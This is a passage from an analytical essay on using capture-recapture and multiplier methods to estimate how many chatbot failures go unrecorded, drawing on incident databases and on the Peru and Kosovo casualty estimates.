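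The model was told to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. That is reasonable for compiling a database, but it biases the measured overlap between lists downwards. The 45-day window may do the same. If a user dies in February and the family sues in October, the records of the death and the lawsuit will probably stay separate unless they cite the same article.

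Jiao and colleagues combined the same three repositories for their study of children, and removed duplicates. Their 1,331 incidents include 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These numbers add up to 1,331, so the study counts each incident under only one repository, even if the others also had it.

Estimating the number of unrecorded incidents requires knowing how many incidents appeared in each combination of repositories, which the paper doesn't report. The missing counts could change the estimate a great deal. For example, if the researchers credited every shared incident to the OECD's monitor, the published figures are compatible with the AI Incident Database having originally had 80 child-related incidents or 300. Applied to only these two lists, the two-list formula gives a total of about 2,770 in the first case, where 33 incidents were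 shared, and about 1,355 in the second, where 253 were shared.

The researchers could have reported the overlap with little extra work, since they had to find the duplicates to remove them. They warn that the repositories may list related events separately, so some duplicates probably remain. Anyone who wanted the overlap would have to go back to the original records or persuade the researchers to list every repository that carried each incident.

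### What matching errors do to the estimate

*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) measures matching errors with two rates. The false negative rate is the share of true pairs that the analyst fails to link, and the false positive rate is the share of all other pairs that the analyst links. Missed matches inflate the capture-recapture estimate and false matches lower it. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) warns that the reduction can be severe.

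The table shows the effect on two lists of about 6,300 entries that share ten of 4 million failures.

| Matching result | Links | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All ten true matches and no others | 10 | 4.0 million |
| Three true matches missed | 7 | 5.7 million |
| Three false matches added | 13 | 3.1 million |
| 1% of the entries without a match linked by mistake | 73 | 0.55 million |

In the last row, the matching software correctly finds no match for 99% of the entries that have no counterpart, yet the estimate is too low by a factor of seven. The two lists form 40 million possible pairs, of which only ten are true matches, so a few false matches per million pairs are enough to outnumber the true ones.

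If the analyst knows the error rates, the correction is simple:

true overlap = (links − expected false links) / (1 − false negative rate).

Suppose the software produces 12 links, and a check suggests that four are false and that the software misses 20% of true matches. The corrected overlap is 8 / 0.8 = 10, which gives the right total. If the expected number of false links were ten instead, the corrected overlap would be 2 / 0.8 = 2.5, and the estimate would rise to 16 million.

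Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because census offices match records on a large scale. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) cites corrections going back to Ding and Fienberg in 1994. It proposes a simpler one whose variance is easy to calculate, which helps analysts decide how many records to match again as a check. The method in *Models of linkage error* doesn't need human reviewers, because it estimates the accuracy of the matching from how many links each record receives. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) uses the estimated parameters of the matching model without deciding which pairs match.

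These methods can't match records that have no details to compare. A census form has a name, an address and a date of birth, but a news story about a chatbot may describe only "a user in Texas". Protecting privacy can make matching harder. Allmendinger and colleagues rightly replace the names of private individuals with placeholders in their published data, but this removes the best way to match records.

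### Model updates and short time windows

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, so fixing the year, product and country does not guarantee a closed population. Kirgis and colleagues saw behaviour reverse on the same API endpoint within two months. One year of failures can therefore contain several populations, each with its own failure rate, and two lists may cover them unequally.

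Suppose a chatbot fails 3,000 times before an update and 1,000 times after it. A newspaper that is losing interest in the story records 20% of the earlier failures and 5% of the later ones. A new helpline records 5% of the earlier failures and 20% of the later ones. The lists have 650 and 350 entries, with 40 in common on average, so the formula gives about 5,700 failures instead of the actual 4,000. If the newspaper had stopped collecting on the day the helpline opened, the lists would have no entries in common and the estimate would be infinite.

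Estimating each version separately avoids this but leaves fewer shared entries for each estimate. If two lists share ten failures over a year and updates divide the year into six equal periods, each period has an average of 1.7 shared failures, and there is a 72% chance that at least one period has none. With 4 million failures a year, each list would need about 6,300 entries to share ten over the whole year, but about 15,500 to share ten in every period.

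Short periods also require accurate dates, which incident records often lack. Abraham and colleagues note that databases typically record incidents by the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event. They estimate the usual delay and use it to reconstruct the number of events over time. This can correct a trend, but it can't show whether a particular failure recorded in August happened before a June update. In the corpus compiled by Jiao and colleagues, incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database are dated only by year. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents.

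Chatbot updates are a problem for the other two positions too, because an old corpus measures an old version. An analyst doing an evidence synthesis can widen the bias prior for that corpus, and one using worst-case bounds can treat every conversation with the new version as unseen.

### The multiplier method

The multiplier method lets epidemiologists estimate the size of a group from a list without matching records. It divides the number of people on a register, such as a clinic's clients, by the share of the whole group who say in a survey that they are on it. Epidemiologists use it for groups that no census counts, such as people who inject drugs, whose numbers matter for planning HIV services.

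The register for a chatbot could be a regulator's complaints file. If 500 people have reported to the regulator that the chatbot encouraged them to harm themselves, and a survey finds that 2% of people with that experience reported it there, the estimated total is 500 / 0.02 = 25,000 people. If the survey finds 1%, the estimate is 50,000.

This is the two-list formula, with a survey question in place of matching records. The survey is the second list, and its respondents can say whether they are on the first, so nobody needs to see names or transcripts. The formula counts people here, so someone who met forty failures is counted once.

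The method requires the register and the survey to use the same definition, period and country. The register also has to count each person once. If the 500 reports came from 400 people, the total is 20,000. Relatives often report on behalf of users, as they did on the web form that Morrin and colleagues analysed, so the survey has to ask about those reports too.

Respondents also have to represent affected users in general. If people who complain to regulators are twice as likely as others to answer the survey, the share rises from 2% to 3.9% and the estimated total falls to about 12,700. Respondents must also remember correctly and answer honestly. If 1% of those who never reported anything say that they did, the share rises from 2% to about 3% and the estimate falls to 16,800.

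Even if all these conditions hold, the survey has to be large. With 1,000 affected respondents, 2% is 20 people, and the 95% interval for the total runs from about 16,000 to 41,000. If 5% of users are affected, finding 1,000 of them requires surveying 20,000 users.

The estimate also leaves out people who don't realise that the chatbot failed them. Donated chat histories could partly solve this, because a researcher could look for failures in the transcripts and then ask the donors whether they had reported them. The 300 donors to the study by Karnam and colleagues had about 138,000 conversations in total. At a failure rate of 1%, about 1,400 of these would be failures, and 28 would be on the register if 2% were reported. At a rate of 0.01%, there would be only about 14 failures, and probably none would have been reported.

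An advantage of the multiplier method is that a company would only have to publish the number of distinct people who complained about a defined failure in a given year. That would expose it less than the detailed accounts that McGregor thinks its lawyers would rather not have in writing. A second register, such as a helpline's, would provide a check, because the same survey could cover both. If the estimate from the complaints file were 25,000 affected people and the estimate from the helpline were 80,000, at least one of the conditions would have to be false.

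## Independence between lists, and what happens when it fails

Even if perfect matching shows exactly how many failures two lists share, the number of unseen failures depends on why the lists overlap. Two newspapers may share many entries because each covers most failures, or because both have poor coverage and subscribe to the same news agency. Capture–recapture therefore needs an assumption that rules out shared sources like this, or at least limits their effect.

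### What each estimate assumes

Two lists are independent if the odds of a failure being on one list are the same whether or not it is on the other. In the earlier example, 18 of the helpline's 90 failures are also in the newspaper and 72 are not, so the odds of being in the newspaper are 1 to 4. The newspaper has 102 failures that the helpline lacks. If the odds are also 1 to 4 for failures the helpline lacks, then 4 × 102 = 408 failures are on neither list.

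The odds ratio compares the two sets of odds. If n11 failures are on both lists, n10 and n01 are on one list only, and n00 are on neither, then

odds ratio = (n11 × n00) / (n10 × n01), so n00 = odds ratio × n10 × n01 / n11.

If the two lists are independent, the odds ratio is 1. An odds ratio of 5 means that a failure known to the helpline has five times the odds of being in the newspaper as one the helpline missed. The odds that a missed failure is in the newspaper are then 1 to 20, so 2,040 failures are on neither list.

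| Odds ratio between the lists | Unseen failures | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 204 | 396 |
| 1 (independence) | 408 | 600 |
| 2 | 816 | 1,008 |
| 5 | 2,040 | 2,232 |

If the lists are positively dependent (an odds ratio above 1), the estimate of 600 is too low, and if they are negatively dependent, it is too high. The overestimate is limited because the true total can't be lower than the 192 failures on the lists, but the underestimate has no limit.

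With three lists, the full log-linear model allows dependence between every pair but assumes, as in the earlier derivation, that the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 is the same on and off list 3. This is the assumption of no highest-order interaction:

(n111 × n001) / (n101 × n011) = (n110 × n000) / (n100 × n010).

The left side is 2.5 in the three-list example, so the estimate of 1,000 unseen failures is correct only if the right side is also 2.5. The equation can be rearranged so that any list takes the role of list 3. Models that leave out a pair term make the stronger assumption that the odds ratio for that pair is 1 both on and off the remaining list.

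With four lists, the assumption is that list 3 changes the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 by the same factor for cases on list 4 as for cases off it. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, doubt that anyone can judge whether this is plausible in a real case. Adding lists therefore gives an analyst more data but makes the assumption harder to defend.

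### How incident lists become dependent

Lum and Ball name shared sources as one cause of positive dependence between lists. In 26 US states, for example, one of the two databases of police killings identified its cases from the media alone. Both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor also rely mainly on news coverage, so a single widely read article can put the same chatbot failure in both.

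One collection may also copy from another. Suppose nine of the 18 failures shared by the newspaper and the helpline are on the helpline's list only because its staff copied them from the newspaper. The helpline then found 81 failures itself, nine of which are also in the newspaper, and the estimate rises from 600 to 120 × 81 / 9 = 1,080. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues report that in Peru the shared records carried clear labels, so analysts could separate them. Incident databases would need to record where each entry came from to allow the same.

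Epidemiologists have the same problem with referrals. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, notes that when the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death, the examining physician probably hears of it from them and records it as work-related. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call people who reach a second source in this way "precaptured". They show that referrals often violate the assumption of no highest-order interaction, so a third list doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

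The error can be large when one list copies from two others. Suppose a newspaper and a helpline each independently record 10% of 20,000 failures. A database finds 10% of all failures by itself and also copies half of the newspaper's entries and half of the helpline's. A failure then has a 10% chance of being in the database if it is on neither list, 55% if it is on one and 77.5% if it is on both. Being in the newspaper multiplies the odds of being in the database by 11 for failures the helpline missed, but only by 2.8 for failures it recorded. The full three-list model assumes these two multipliers are equal. It estimates about 3,700 unseen failures when there are 14,580, and a total of about 9,200 instead of 20,000. Using only the newspaper and the helpline would have given the correct total.

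Lists can be dependent even if their compilers never read each other's work. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which makes sources positively dependent. Chatbot failures probably differ even more in how visible they are. If there were 10,000 failures, 1,000 of them dramatic, and two lists each recorded 40% of the dramatic ones and 1% of the rest, each list would have 490 entries and they would share about 161. The two-list formula would then give a total of about 1,500, in effect counting the dramatic failures and missing most of the ordinary ones. The odds ratio between the lists would be nearly 14, even with no contact between the compilers.

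Lawsuits probably create strong positive dependence between lists, because court filings are public, journalists report on them, and the databases then add those reports. A list of lawsuits and a list of news reports would therefore overlap heavily even if almost no failures led to a lawsuit or a news report. Confidentiality also makes lists positively dependent, because a failure settled privately or mentioned only to a therapist is less likely to appear on any list. A failure with no chance of appearing on any list does not affect the overlap.

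Negative dependence occurs when collectors divide the work, for instance by language, or when an editor skips incidents that another database already covers. Missing records can also cause it. The Izmir researchers couldn't get the first three and a half months of one hospital's laboratory data, so cases that the hospital reported in those months were less likely to be on the laboratory list. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, the odds ratio between a list of breast cancer cases discussed at hospital team meetings and a list of cases found by a screening programme was 0.52. Those two lists together gave an estimate of 958 cases, while pairing each with a pathology register gave 814 and 766.

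Positive dependence seems to be more common, at least for killings. Lum and Ball split data from five countries by region and period, then estimated the dependence between pairs of lists. The share of pairs with positive dependence ranged from 68% in Syria to 93% in Kosovo. They then applied these odds ratios to the US police killings, which raised the official estimate for the eight years from 7,427 to about 10,000 and corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly 2.4 between the two US databases. Killings in Syria or Colombia may not be a good guide to US police records, and they would be a worse guide to complaints about chatbots. Still, expecting positive dependence between AI incident lists is more reasonable than assuming there is none.

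### Why the lists can't test the assumption

Two lists are not enough to test independence, because every odds ratio in the first table fits the counts of 102, 72 and 18 perfectly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews nine capture–recapture studies of French hospital data, eight of which matched the hospital records to only one other database.

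With a third list, an analyst can partly test whether lists 1 and 2 are independent by calculating their odds ratio among the failures on list 3, where all four cells of the two-by-two table can be counted. But the estimate of unseen failures depends on the odds ratio among failures missing from list 3, which can't be calculated because one of its cells is the number of unseen failures.

Heterogeneity makes the problem worse, because different mixtures of easy and hard cases can produce the same counts. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove this in an appendix. Their construction can be used to build an example in which three lists work independently and any given failure has the same chance of being on each list.

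| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that are harder to record | 6,000, with a 20% chance per list | 4,000, with a 10% chance per list |
| Failures that are easier to record | 1,000, with a 40% chance per list | 4,000, with a 30% chance per list |
| On one particular list only | 912 | 912 |
| On one particular pair of lists only | 288 | 288 |
| On all three lists | 112 | 112 |
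| On no list | 3,288 | 4,288 |
| Total | 7,000 | 8,000 |

The expected counts in all seven visible cells are the same, so no statistical test on the lists could tell the two populations apart, however many failures the lists recorded. The totals differ by 1,000 here but could differ by any amount, because adding a million failures with no chance of appearing on a list would leave every visible count unchanged. Ecologists reached similar conclusions about animals that differ in how easy they are to catch. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues cite William Link's 2003 work on this and use a definition of identifiability he helped establish.

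They also prove that the latent class models described earlier identify the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as latent groups. Three lists therefore allow just one group, which is the same as assuming that all three lists are independent, and four lists allow two groups. Analysts often fit more groups than this. Their estimates may still be accurate, but the theory does not guarantee it.

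Data from the Kosovo war show how much the choice of assumption can matter. Four lists name 4,400 people killed between March and June 1999. The American Bar Association's list has 1,528 of them, Human Rights Watch's has 685, and 108 are on both. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues think these two lists may be independent, because they covered similar regions and neither organisation tried to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to the other. Under that assumption, the two-list formula gives 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,700 deaths (8,100 to 11,300). Assuming instead that there is no highest-order interaction among all four lists gives 16,900 (5,300 to 28,600). Both estimates use the same records, and the observed counts contradict neither assumption.

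Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend choosing the assumption from knowledge of how the organisations compiled their lists, before comparing how well models fit. They say an analyst who can't justify any assumption should publish no estimate. An analyst who can justify assuming no highest-order interaction should use the model that includes every other term, because dropping terms adds assumptions. In the three-list chatbot example, the analyst would then accept the unstable estimate of 1,224 failures instead of the 564 from the model with the best BIC.

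### Merging, stratifying and conditioning

The simplest remedy for two dependent lists is to merge them. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* reports that two official death registers depended heavily on each other, so the researchers merged them and compared the result with church records. The cancer researchers did the same with the team meetings and the screening programme, and estimated about 803 cases. Merging removes the dependence between the two lists but not their dependence on the rest. With three lists, it leaves only two, which the analyst has to assume are independent. In the example of the database that copies, merging it with the newspaper wouldn't help, because it also copies from the helpline.

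Stratifying works if the analyst knows which trait makes failures more visible. In the example, the separate estimate for the 1,000 dramatic failures is 400 × 400 / 160 = 1,000, which is correct. For the 9,000 ordinary failures, each list has 90 entries and the expected overlap is 0.9, so there is about a 41% chance that the lists share none and the formula gives infinity. The least visible failures are the ones an analyst most needs to estimate, but they also produce the least overlap. Severity is also a matter of judgement, and if the newspaper's editors and the helpline's staff rate the same failure differently, it will fall into two strata.

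An analyst can condition on several traits at once, such as age, country and date, instead of dividing failures into a few strata. *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for the R programming language, shows that the total is identified if two lists are independent among people with the same recorded traits. Machine learning can estimate how the chance of appearing on each list varies with those traits. This approach replaces one untestable assumption with another, that the records include every trait that affects both lists. News stories about chatbots often leave out the user's age and the date of the conversation, and no database records how embarrassed a user was.

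Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, assume independence between any two lists only among people with the same traits who are missing from all the other lists. In the three-list chatbot example, ignoring traits, lists 1 and 2 would be independent among failures missing from list 3, and the estimate would be 80 × 60 / 12 = 400 unseen failures. This assumption is weaker than independence everywhere, and it differs from assuming no highest-order interaction, which gives 1,000.

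They tested the approach on the 24,692 documented victims of Peru's internal conflict, using sex, age and place as traits. Their three-list estimate, which assumes no highest-order interaction, depended on the minimum value the analyst set for estimated probabilities. The minimum is needed because the formula divides by the estimated probabilities of particular patterns of lists, and for some kinds of victim one of those patterns is so rare that its estimated probability is near zero.

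| Floor on each pattern's probability | Estimated victims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 million | 24,692 to 80 million |
| 1% | 121,733 | 24,692 to 456,336 |
| 4% | 69,970 | 64,528 to 75,413 |
| 10% | 52,215 | 51,073 to 53,356 |

Without a floor, the estimate is larger than Peru's population in 1980. The highest floor gives the narrowest interval, but the floor is an arbitrary number. Assuming that two lists are independent among victims missing from the other lists gave a more stable estimate. With a floor of 1%, that estimate was 67,177 victims (50,287 to 84,067).

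### Lists that barely overlap

Some pairs of lists have no cases in common. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2019) says this is normal for lists of human trafficking victims. Two lists may be unable to overlap, perhaps because of how the organisations work, or being on one list may make a case less likely to be on the other, or the lists may be too short for any overlap to show up. Analysts often can't tell which explanation is right, because they see only a label for each list, to protect confidentiality. Lists of chatbot failures would often be this short too, and some would have to be anonymous.

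When two lists share no entries, the best estimate of the dependence term between them is minus infinity, which corresponds to an expected overlap of zero. Standard software handles this poorly. For one pair of Dutch lists, it returned a term of about −21 with a standard error of 5,778 and a p-value of 0.997, so an analyst would conclude that the lists show no sign of dependence. Chan and colleagues set the term to minus infinity directly and got a p-value of 0.0009.

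Their method also checks whether an estimate exists and whether the remaining counts identify it, which matters for short lists. If lists 1 and 2 share no failures, the three-list model loses two of its seven counts and one of its seven terms, leaving five counts to determine six terms. The analyst then has to drop at least one more pair term, which assumes that the two lists in that pair are independent given the third. The method still needs the assumption about unseen cases, because its models include dependence between pairs of lists but set all higher terms to zero.

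Another response is to estimate only the number of failures whose chance of being recorded is above a threshold. In the simulations in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016), this estimate had a lower average error than estimates of the total, even when the error was measured against the total.

### Bounding the dependence

Analysts can also let the dependence vary within limits and report the range of totals. For three lists, Dulce Rubio and Kennedy assume that the odds ratio for lists 1 and 2 differs by at most a factor of exp(δ) between failures on list 3 and failures missing from it. The number of unseen failures then lies between exp(−δ) and exp(δ) times the usual estimate. For two lists, they assume that the odds ratio itself lies between exp(−δ) and exp(δ).

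In the three-list example, the odds ratio among failures on list 3 is 2.5. Setting δ to ln 2, or about 0.69, allows the odds ratio among failures not on list 3 to be anywhere from 1.25 to 5, so the number of unseen failures is between 500 and 2,000 and the total is between 724 and 2,224. Sampling error would widen this range a lot, because only four failures are on all three lists.

For Peru, Dulce Rubio and Kennedy set δ to 0.2, which allows the odds ratios to differ by about 22%. Their three-list estimate then ran from 63,991 to 74,121 victims, or from 58,593 to 79,918 with sampling error included. The range is fairly narrow because δ is small. In the copying-database example, the two odds ratios were 11 and 2.8, so δ would have to be at least 1.36 for the range to include the true number of unseen failures, 14,580. Even δ = ln 2, which allows a twofold difference, would give a range of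 only about 1,900 to 7,500.

Choosing δ therefore requires evidence on how the lists were compiled. For Kosovo, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues knew that Human Rights Watch had picked regions partly based on reports of abuses, which made positive dependence between its list and the Bar Association's plausible. An odds ratio of 1.4 would raise their estimate from 9,700 deaths to 12,900, and an odds ratio of almost 2 would raise it to the 16,900 given by the four-list assumption. They regard the need for that much dependence as a further reason to doubt the larger figure. For AI incidents, researchers could start by interviewing database editors about where they find their cases.

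### Chao's lower bound

If heterogeneity is the only problem, the lists can still provide a lower bound on the number of unseen failures. The statistician Anne Chao derived one from f1, the number of failures on exactly one list, and f2, the number on exactly two. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses her bound for whooping cough, because doctors are less likely to test for and report milder cases in older patients.

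Suppose there are three equally thorough lists, and each failure has its own chance p of being on any one of them. The expected number of unseen failures, f0, is the sum of (1 − p)³ over all failures. Likewise, f1 is the sum of 3p(1 − p)² and f2 is the sum of 3p²(1 − p). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of a sum of products can't exceed the product of the two sums of squares, so

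(f1 / 3)² ≤ f0 × (f2 / 3), and therefore f0 ≥ f1² / (3 × f2).

The two sides are equal if every failure has the same p. Any variation in p makes the true number larger than the bound. In the three-list example, f1 = 80 + 60 + 50 = 190 and f2 = 12 + 10 + 8 = 30, so the bound is 36,100 / 90, or about 401 unseen failures. With the 224 failures on the lists, the total is at least 625.

The bound is itself an estimate. If chance had put 20 failures rather than 30 on exactly two lists, the bound would be about 602, and with 40 it would be about 301.

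Unequal coverage can make the bound invalid. For example, if three independent lists record 50%, 5% and 5% of 1,000 equally visible failures, about 451 failures are on no list, 499 are on exactly one and 49 are on exactly two. The formula gives about 1,700 unseen failures, nearly four times the true number, so the result is not a lower bound. Most failures on exactly one list are there because one list is thorough, but they raise the estimate as if all three lists missed a lot.

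A variant of the formula handles this case by replacing f1² / 3 with the sum of the pairwise products of the three single-list counts. It gives the correct 451 here. In the chatbot example it gives (80 × 60 + 80 × 50 + 60 × 50) / 30, or about 393, which is close to 401 because those lists are similar in length. The variant still assumes that if a failure is easier for one list to record, it is easier for the others in the same proportion. If a failure on one list is less likely to appear on the others, f2 shrinks and both formulas can exceed the true number. Halving f2 to 15 in the chatbot example, with the single-list counts unchanged, would double the supposed floor to about 800.

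## How overlap estimates of casualties and hidden populations have held up

Analysts can't test the central assumption of a capture–recapture estimate with the lists behind it, but they sometimes can with a later, fuller count. War deaths are the best examples, because people keep collecting names for years after the fighting stops. In Peru and in Kosovo, analysts estimated the death toll from overlapping lists, critics called the estimate far too high, and a list that the analysts hadn't used now allows a comparison.

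### Peru's truth commission

From 1980 to 2000, the Peruvian state fought Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. Estimates of the death toll usually ranged from 23,000 to 35,000 until 2003, when the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission put the number of dead and disappeared at 69,280 (61,007 to 77,552). Ball, Asher and colleagues (2003) explain how they reached that figure in *How many Peruvians have died*.

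The commission's list contained 18,397 victims from testimony it had collected, the national ombudsman's list contained 4,778, and a merged list from human rights groups and the Red Cross contained 6,552. Matching the three lists gave 24,692 different people, 1,214 of whom were on all three.

| Who killed them | Victims on any list | Only on the commission's list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
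| The state | 11,564 | 3,888 | 20,458 (17,023 to 23,893) |
| Shining Path | 9,243 | 8,768 | 31,331 (24,823 to 37,840) |
| Others or unidentified | 3,885 | 3,138 | 15,967 (11,858 to 20,076) |

The ombudsman and the human rights groups had concentrated on crimes by the state, so 95% of the documented Shining Path victims were only on the commission's list. The analysts therefore had to use different methods to estimate killings by the state and killings by the Shining Path.

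For killings by the state, they divided the country into 59 regions and tried seven of the eight possible log-linear models in each, leaving out the one with all three pair terms. They rejected models that fitted too closely as well as those that fitted badly. The next table shows the results of applying three of the eight models to the national counts of these killings.

| Pair terms in the model | Killings on no list | Total |
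|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman with rights groups | 8,700 | 20,300 |
| Ombudsman with each of the other two lists | 15,700 | 27,300 |
| All three | 48,200 | 59,800 |

Neither of the simpler models fits the national counts. Simpler models fitted well enough within regions, and the regional estimates add up to 20,458, about a third of 59,800. The lower total is right if the lists looked dependent mainly because they all covered some regions better than others.

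Dividing the data by region alone could not solve the problem for Shining Path, because only 187 of its victims on the commission's list were also on another list, about three per region. Ball and colleagues instead estimated the killings by the state and Shining Path together, then subtracted their estimate for the state. They estimated the third group's killings by a similar subtraction.

The analysts also checked their estimate for Ayacucho, the department with the most victims, against census data. They started with its 1981 census population of 503,392, added births, subtracted ordinary deaths and allowed for migration to predict its 1993 population, then compared the prediction with that year's census. More people were missing than the 26,259 deaths they had estimated, so they called their estimate a reasonable lower limit. This is weak support, because anyone who fled Ayacucho without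 appearing in the migration figures would also count as missing.

### Rendon's lower estimates

Silvio Rendon has argued that the subtraction inflated the total. In *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties* (2012), he fitted a different model to the commission's data and got about 28,000 deaths, 60% of them by the state. In 2019 he instead estimated Shining Path's killings directly in the nine regions where the lists overlapped enough, then extrapolated to the rest of the country. This gave 18,341 killings by Shining Path, compared with the commission's 31,331, and a total for all perpetrators of about 48,000. That total is about 21,000 below the commission's, and the lower figure for Shining Path accounts for about 13,000 of the difference.

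Rendon makes a good case against the subtraction. Each model predicts how many victims are on each combination of lists. If the combined model predicts ten victims on a certain pair of lists and the state's model predicts twelve, the subtraction gives minus two for Shining Path. By his count, the chosen models produce at least one negative number in 26 of 58 regions. In 14 regions the chosen model reproduces the combined counts exactly, so its fit is no evidence that it is right. He finds only one region where the subtraction meets all the standards the commission's analysts set for their models.

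Rendon's own method has a different weakness, which is that it can estimate deaths directly only in regions where the lists overlap, and lists overlap most where few deaths are missing from them. Extrapolating from those regions therefore tends to give too low a total. Rendon replies that the nine regions he estimated directly contain 44% of the documented Shining Path victims, and that his estimates for the other regions are larger than for those nine.

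### A government list as a test

Peru's ministry for women compiled its own list from a survey of victims it ran between 2001 and 2006, according to Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2020) in *Supplemental Materials to “Reality and risk”*. The commission's analysts did not have this list in 2003. It attributes 12,442 deaths to Shining Path. The earlier lists, slightly corrected, attribute 9,336 deaths to the group, and 4,090 people appear in both the ministry's list and the earlier ones.

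If Shining Path killed 18,341 people, as Rendon estimated, the earlier lists covered 51% of them, and a new list compiled independently should share about 51% of its names with those lists. If it killed 31,331, the share should be about 30%. The actual share is 33%. The two-list formula gives 9,336 × 12,442 / 4,090, or about 28,400 deaths, which is inside the commission's interval and more than 50% above Rendon's figure.

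Rendon draws the opposite conclusion from the same list, because the combined sources name 17,687 Shining Path victims, which is closer to his estimate of 18,341 than to 31,331 and lies within his confidence interval. But a count of documented victims is only a minimum, so an estimate isn't more likely to be right because it is close to that count. If Rendon's estimate were right, all the lists together would have missed fewer than 700 victims, and the ministry's list would probably have shared about 6,300 names with the earlier ones instead of 4,090.

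The overlap could also be too small because families who had testified to the commission did not want to do so again, or because the matching missed some pairs. Manrique-Vallier and Ball, who did the matching, are also two of the commission's original analysts. They seem to have searched hard for matches, since they found 619 duplicates in the ministry's list that its staff had missed.

They also tested Rendon's method in Chungui, a district where a local organisation had recorded many killings by Shining Path. When they left out that organisation's list, his method estimated 206 deaths, with an interval of 204 to 208. The lists already named 422, so even a very narrow interval can be far below the documented count.

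The ministry's list casts the most doubt on the 2012 estimate. Together the lists now include 34,962 different people, so the total could be 28,000 only if the matching missed about 7,000 duplicates. The ministry also attributes 61% of the deaths on its list to Shining Path, which supports the commission's finding that the guerrillas killed more people than the state did.

### The 2019 estimate with seven lists

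A reanalysis from the commission's side shows how much uncertainty remains even with better data. In *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019) added the ministry's list, stopped merging the smaller lists and dropped the subtraction. They used a latent class model, the kind Ball had tried on the Guatemalan data. All the versions below estimate each perpetrator separately.

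| Version | Total deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No regions | 80,562 | 67,470 to 111,808 |
| 12 regions | 64,212 | 56,634 to 73,063 |
| 26 regions | 59,900 | 56,518 to 67,089 |
| 26 regions, unidentified killers assigned, diffuse prior | 65,958 | 61,462 to 75,387 |
| 26 regions, unidentified killers assigned, conservative prior | 58,234 | 56,741 to 61,289 |

Dividing the country into 12 regions cut the estimate of killings by the state from 33,840 to 17,621, while the estimate of killings by Shining Path hardly changed. The latent groups, which were meant to account for differences among victims, evidently did not account for differences between places. In central Ayacucho, where the lists documented 3,533 killings by the state, a log-linear model estimated 7,699 and the latent class model estimated 4,367.

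The last two rows differ only in the prior for a victim's chance of being on a list. In nearly all regions, the diffuse prior treats every chance as equally likely. The conservative prior favors higher chances, averaging two-thirds, and carries about as much weight as three observations. It lowers the total by about 7,700, nearly all of it in killings by the state, and the two intervals don't overlap. The conservative prior has such a large effect despite its small weight because, in some groups of victims, many of the lists share no names, so the data provide little information about how many people are missing from all of them.

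Manrique-Vallier and colleagues recommend the lower figure, which is below the entire 2003 interval, though their diffuse estimate is inside it. Other analyses of the Peruvian lists add less than they seem to. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy consider their estimate of 69,970 consistent with earlier work, but it depends heavily on the lower limit they chose for the probabilities. Agreement between two models of the same lists also doesn't rule out flaws the lists share.

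One of the safeguards in the 2019 study would be easy to copy. Analysts who keep dividing the data until the results look sensible can influence the total without meaning to. To guard against this, two of the three authors ran the computations and did not show the results to the third, who drew the new regional boundaries from what he knew about the conflict.

### Kosovo

Kosovo is a stricter test than Peru because an organisation there later tried to name every victim. In 2000 the American Bar Association's initiative for Central and Eastern Europe, ABA/CEELI, estimated that over 10,000 Kosovar Albanians had been killed between March and June 1999. *Killings and Refugee Flow in Kosovo* (Ball, Betts and colleagues, 2002) was a report for the UN tribunal trying Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president. It estimated 10,356 deaths from the four lists described in the previous section,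 which named about 4,400 victims.

Defence lawyers called the estimate unscientific, and other critics doubted that such thorough efforts to record deaths could have missed more than half of them. HRDAG defends the estimate by citing two other sources, a survey published in 2000 and the Kosovo Memory Book, which the Humanitarian Law Centre Kosovo released in 2011 after more than a decade of collecting records.

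| Source | Period | Who is counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap estimate | March to June 1999 | Kosovar Albanian civilians | 10,356 (9,002 to 12,122) |
| Survey | January 1998 to September 1999 | People killed in Kosovo | 12,000 (5,500 to 18,300) |
| Kosovo Memory Book | January 1998 to December 1999 | All violent deaths and disappearances, including some soldiers | About 14,000 |

The survey is a poor test because its interval is compatible with almost any proposed estimate. The Memory Book is a much better test, but it covers two years instead of four months and includes more kinds of victim. It would match the estimate exactly if 74% of its 14,000 records were Albanian civilians killed between March and June 1999. Any share from 64% to 87% would put the count of those victims inside the estimate's interval. HRDAG reports that most of the recorded deaths fall in those months and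 that their distribution over time and place closely follows the estimate. This makes a share in that range plausible but does not establish it.

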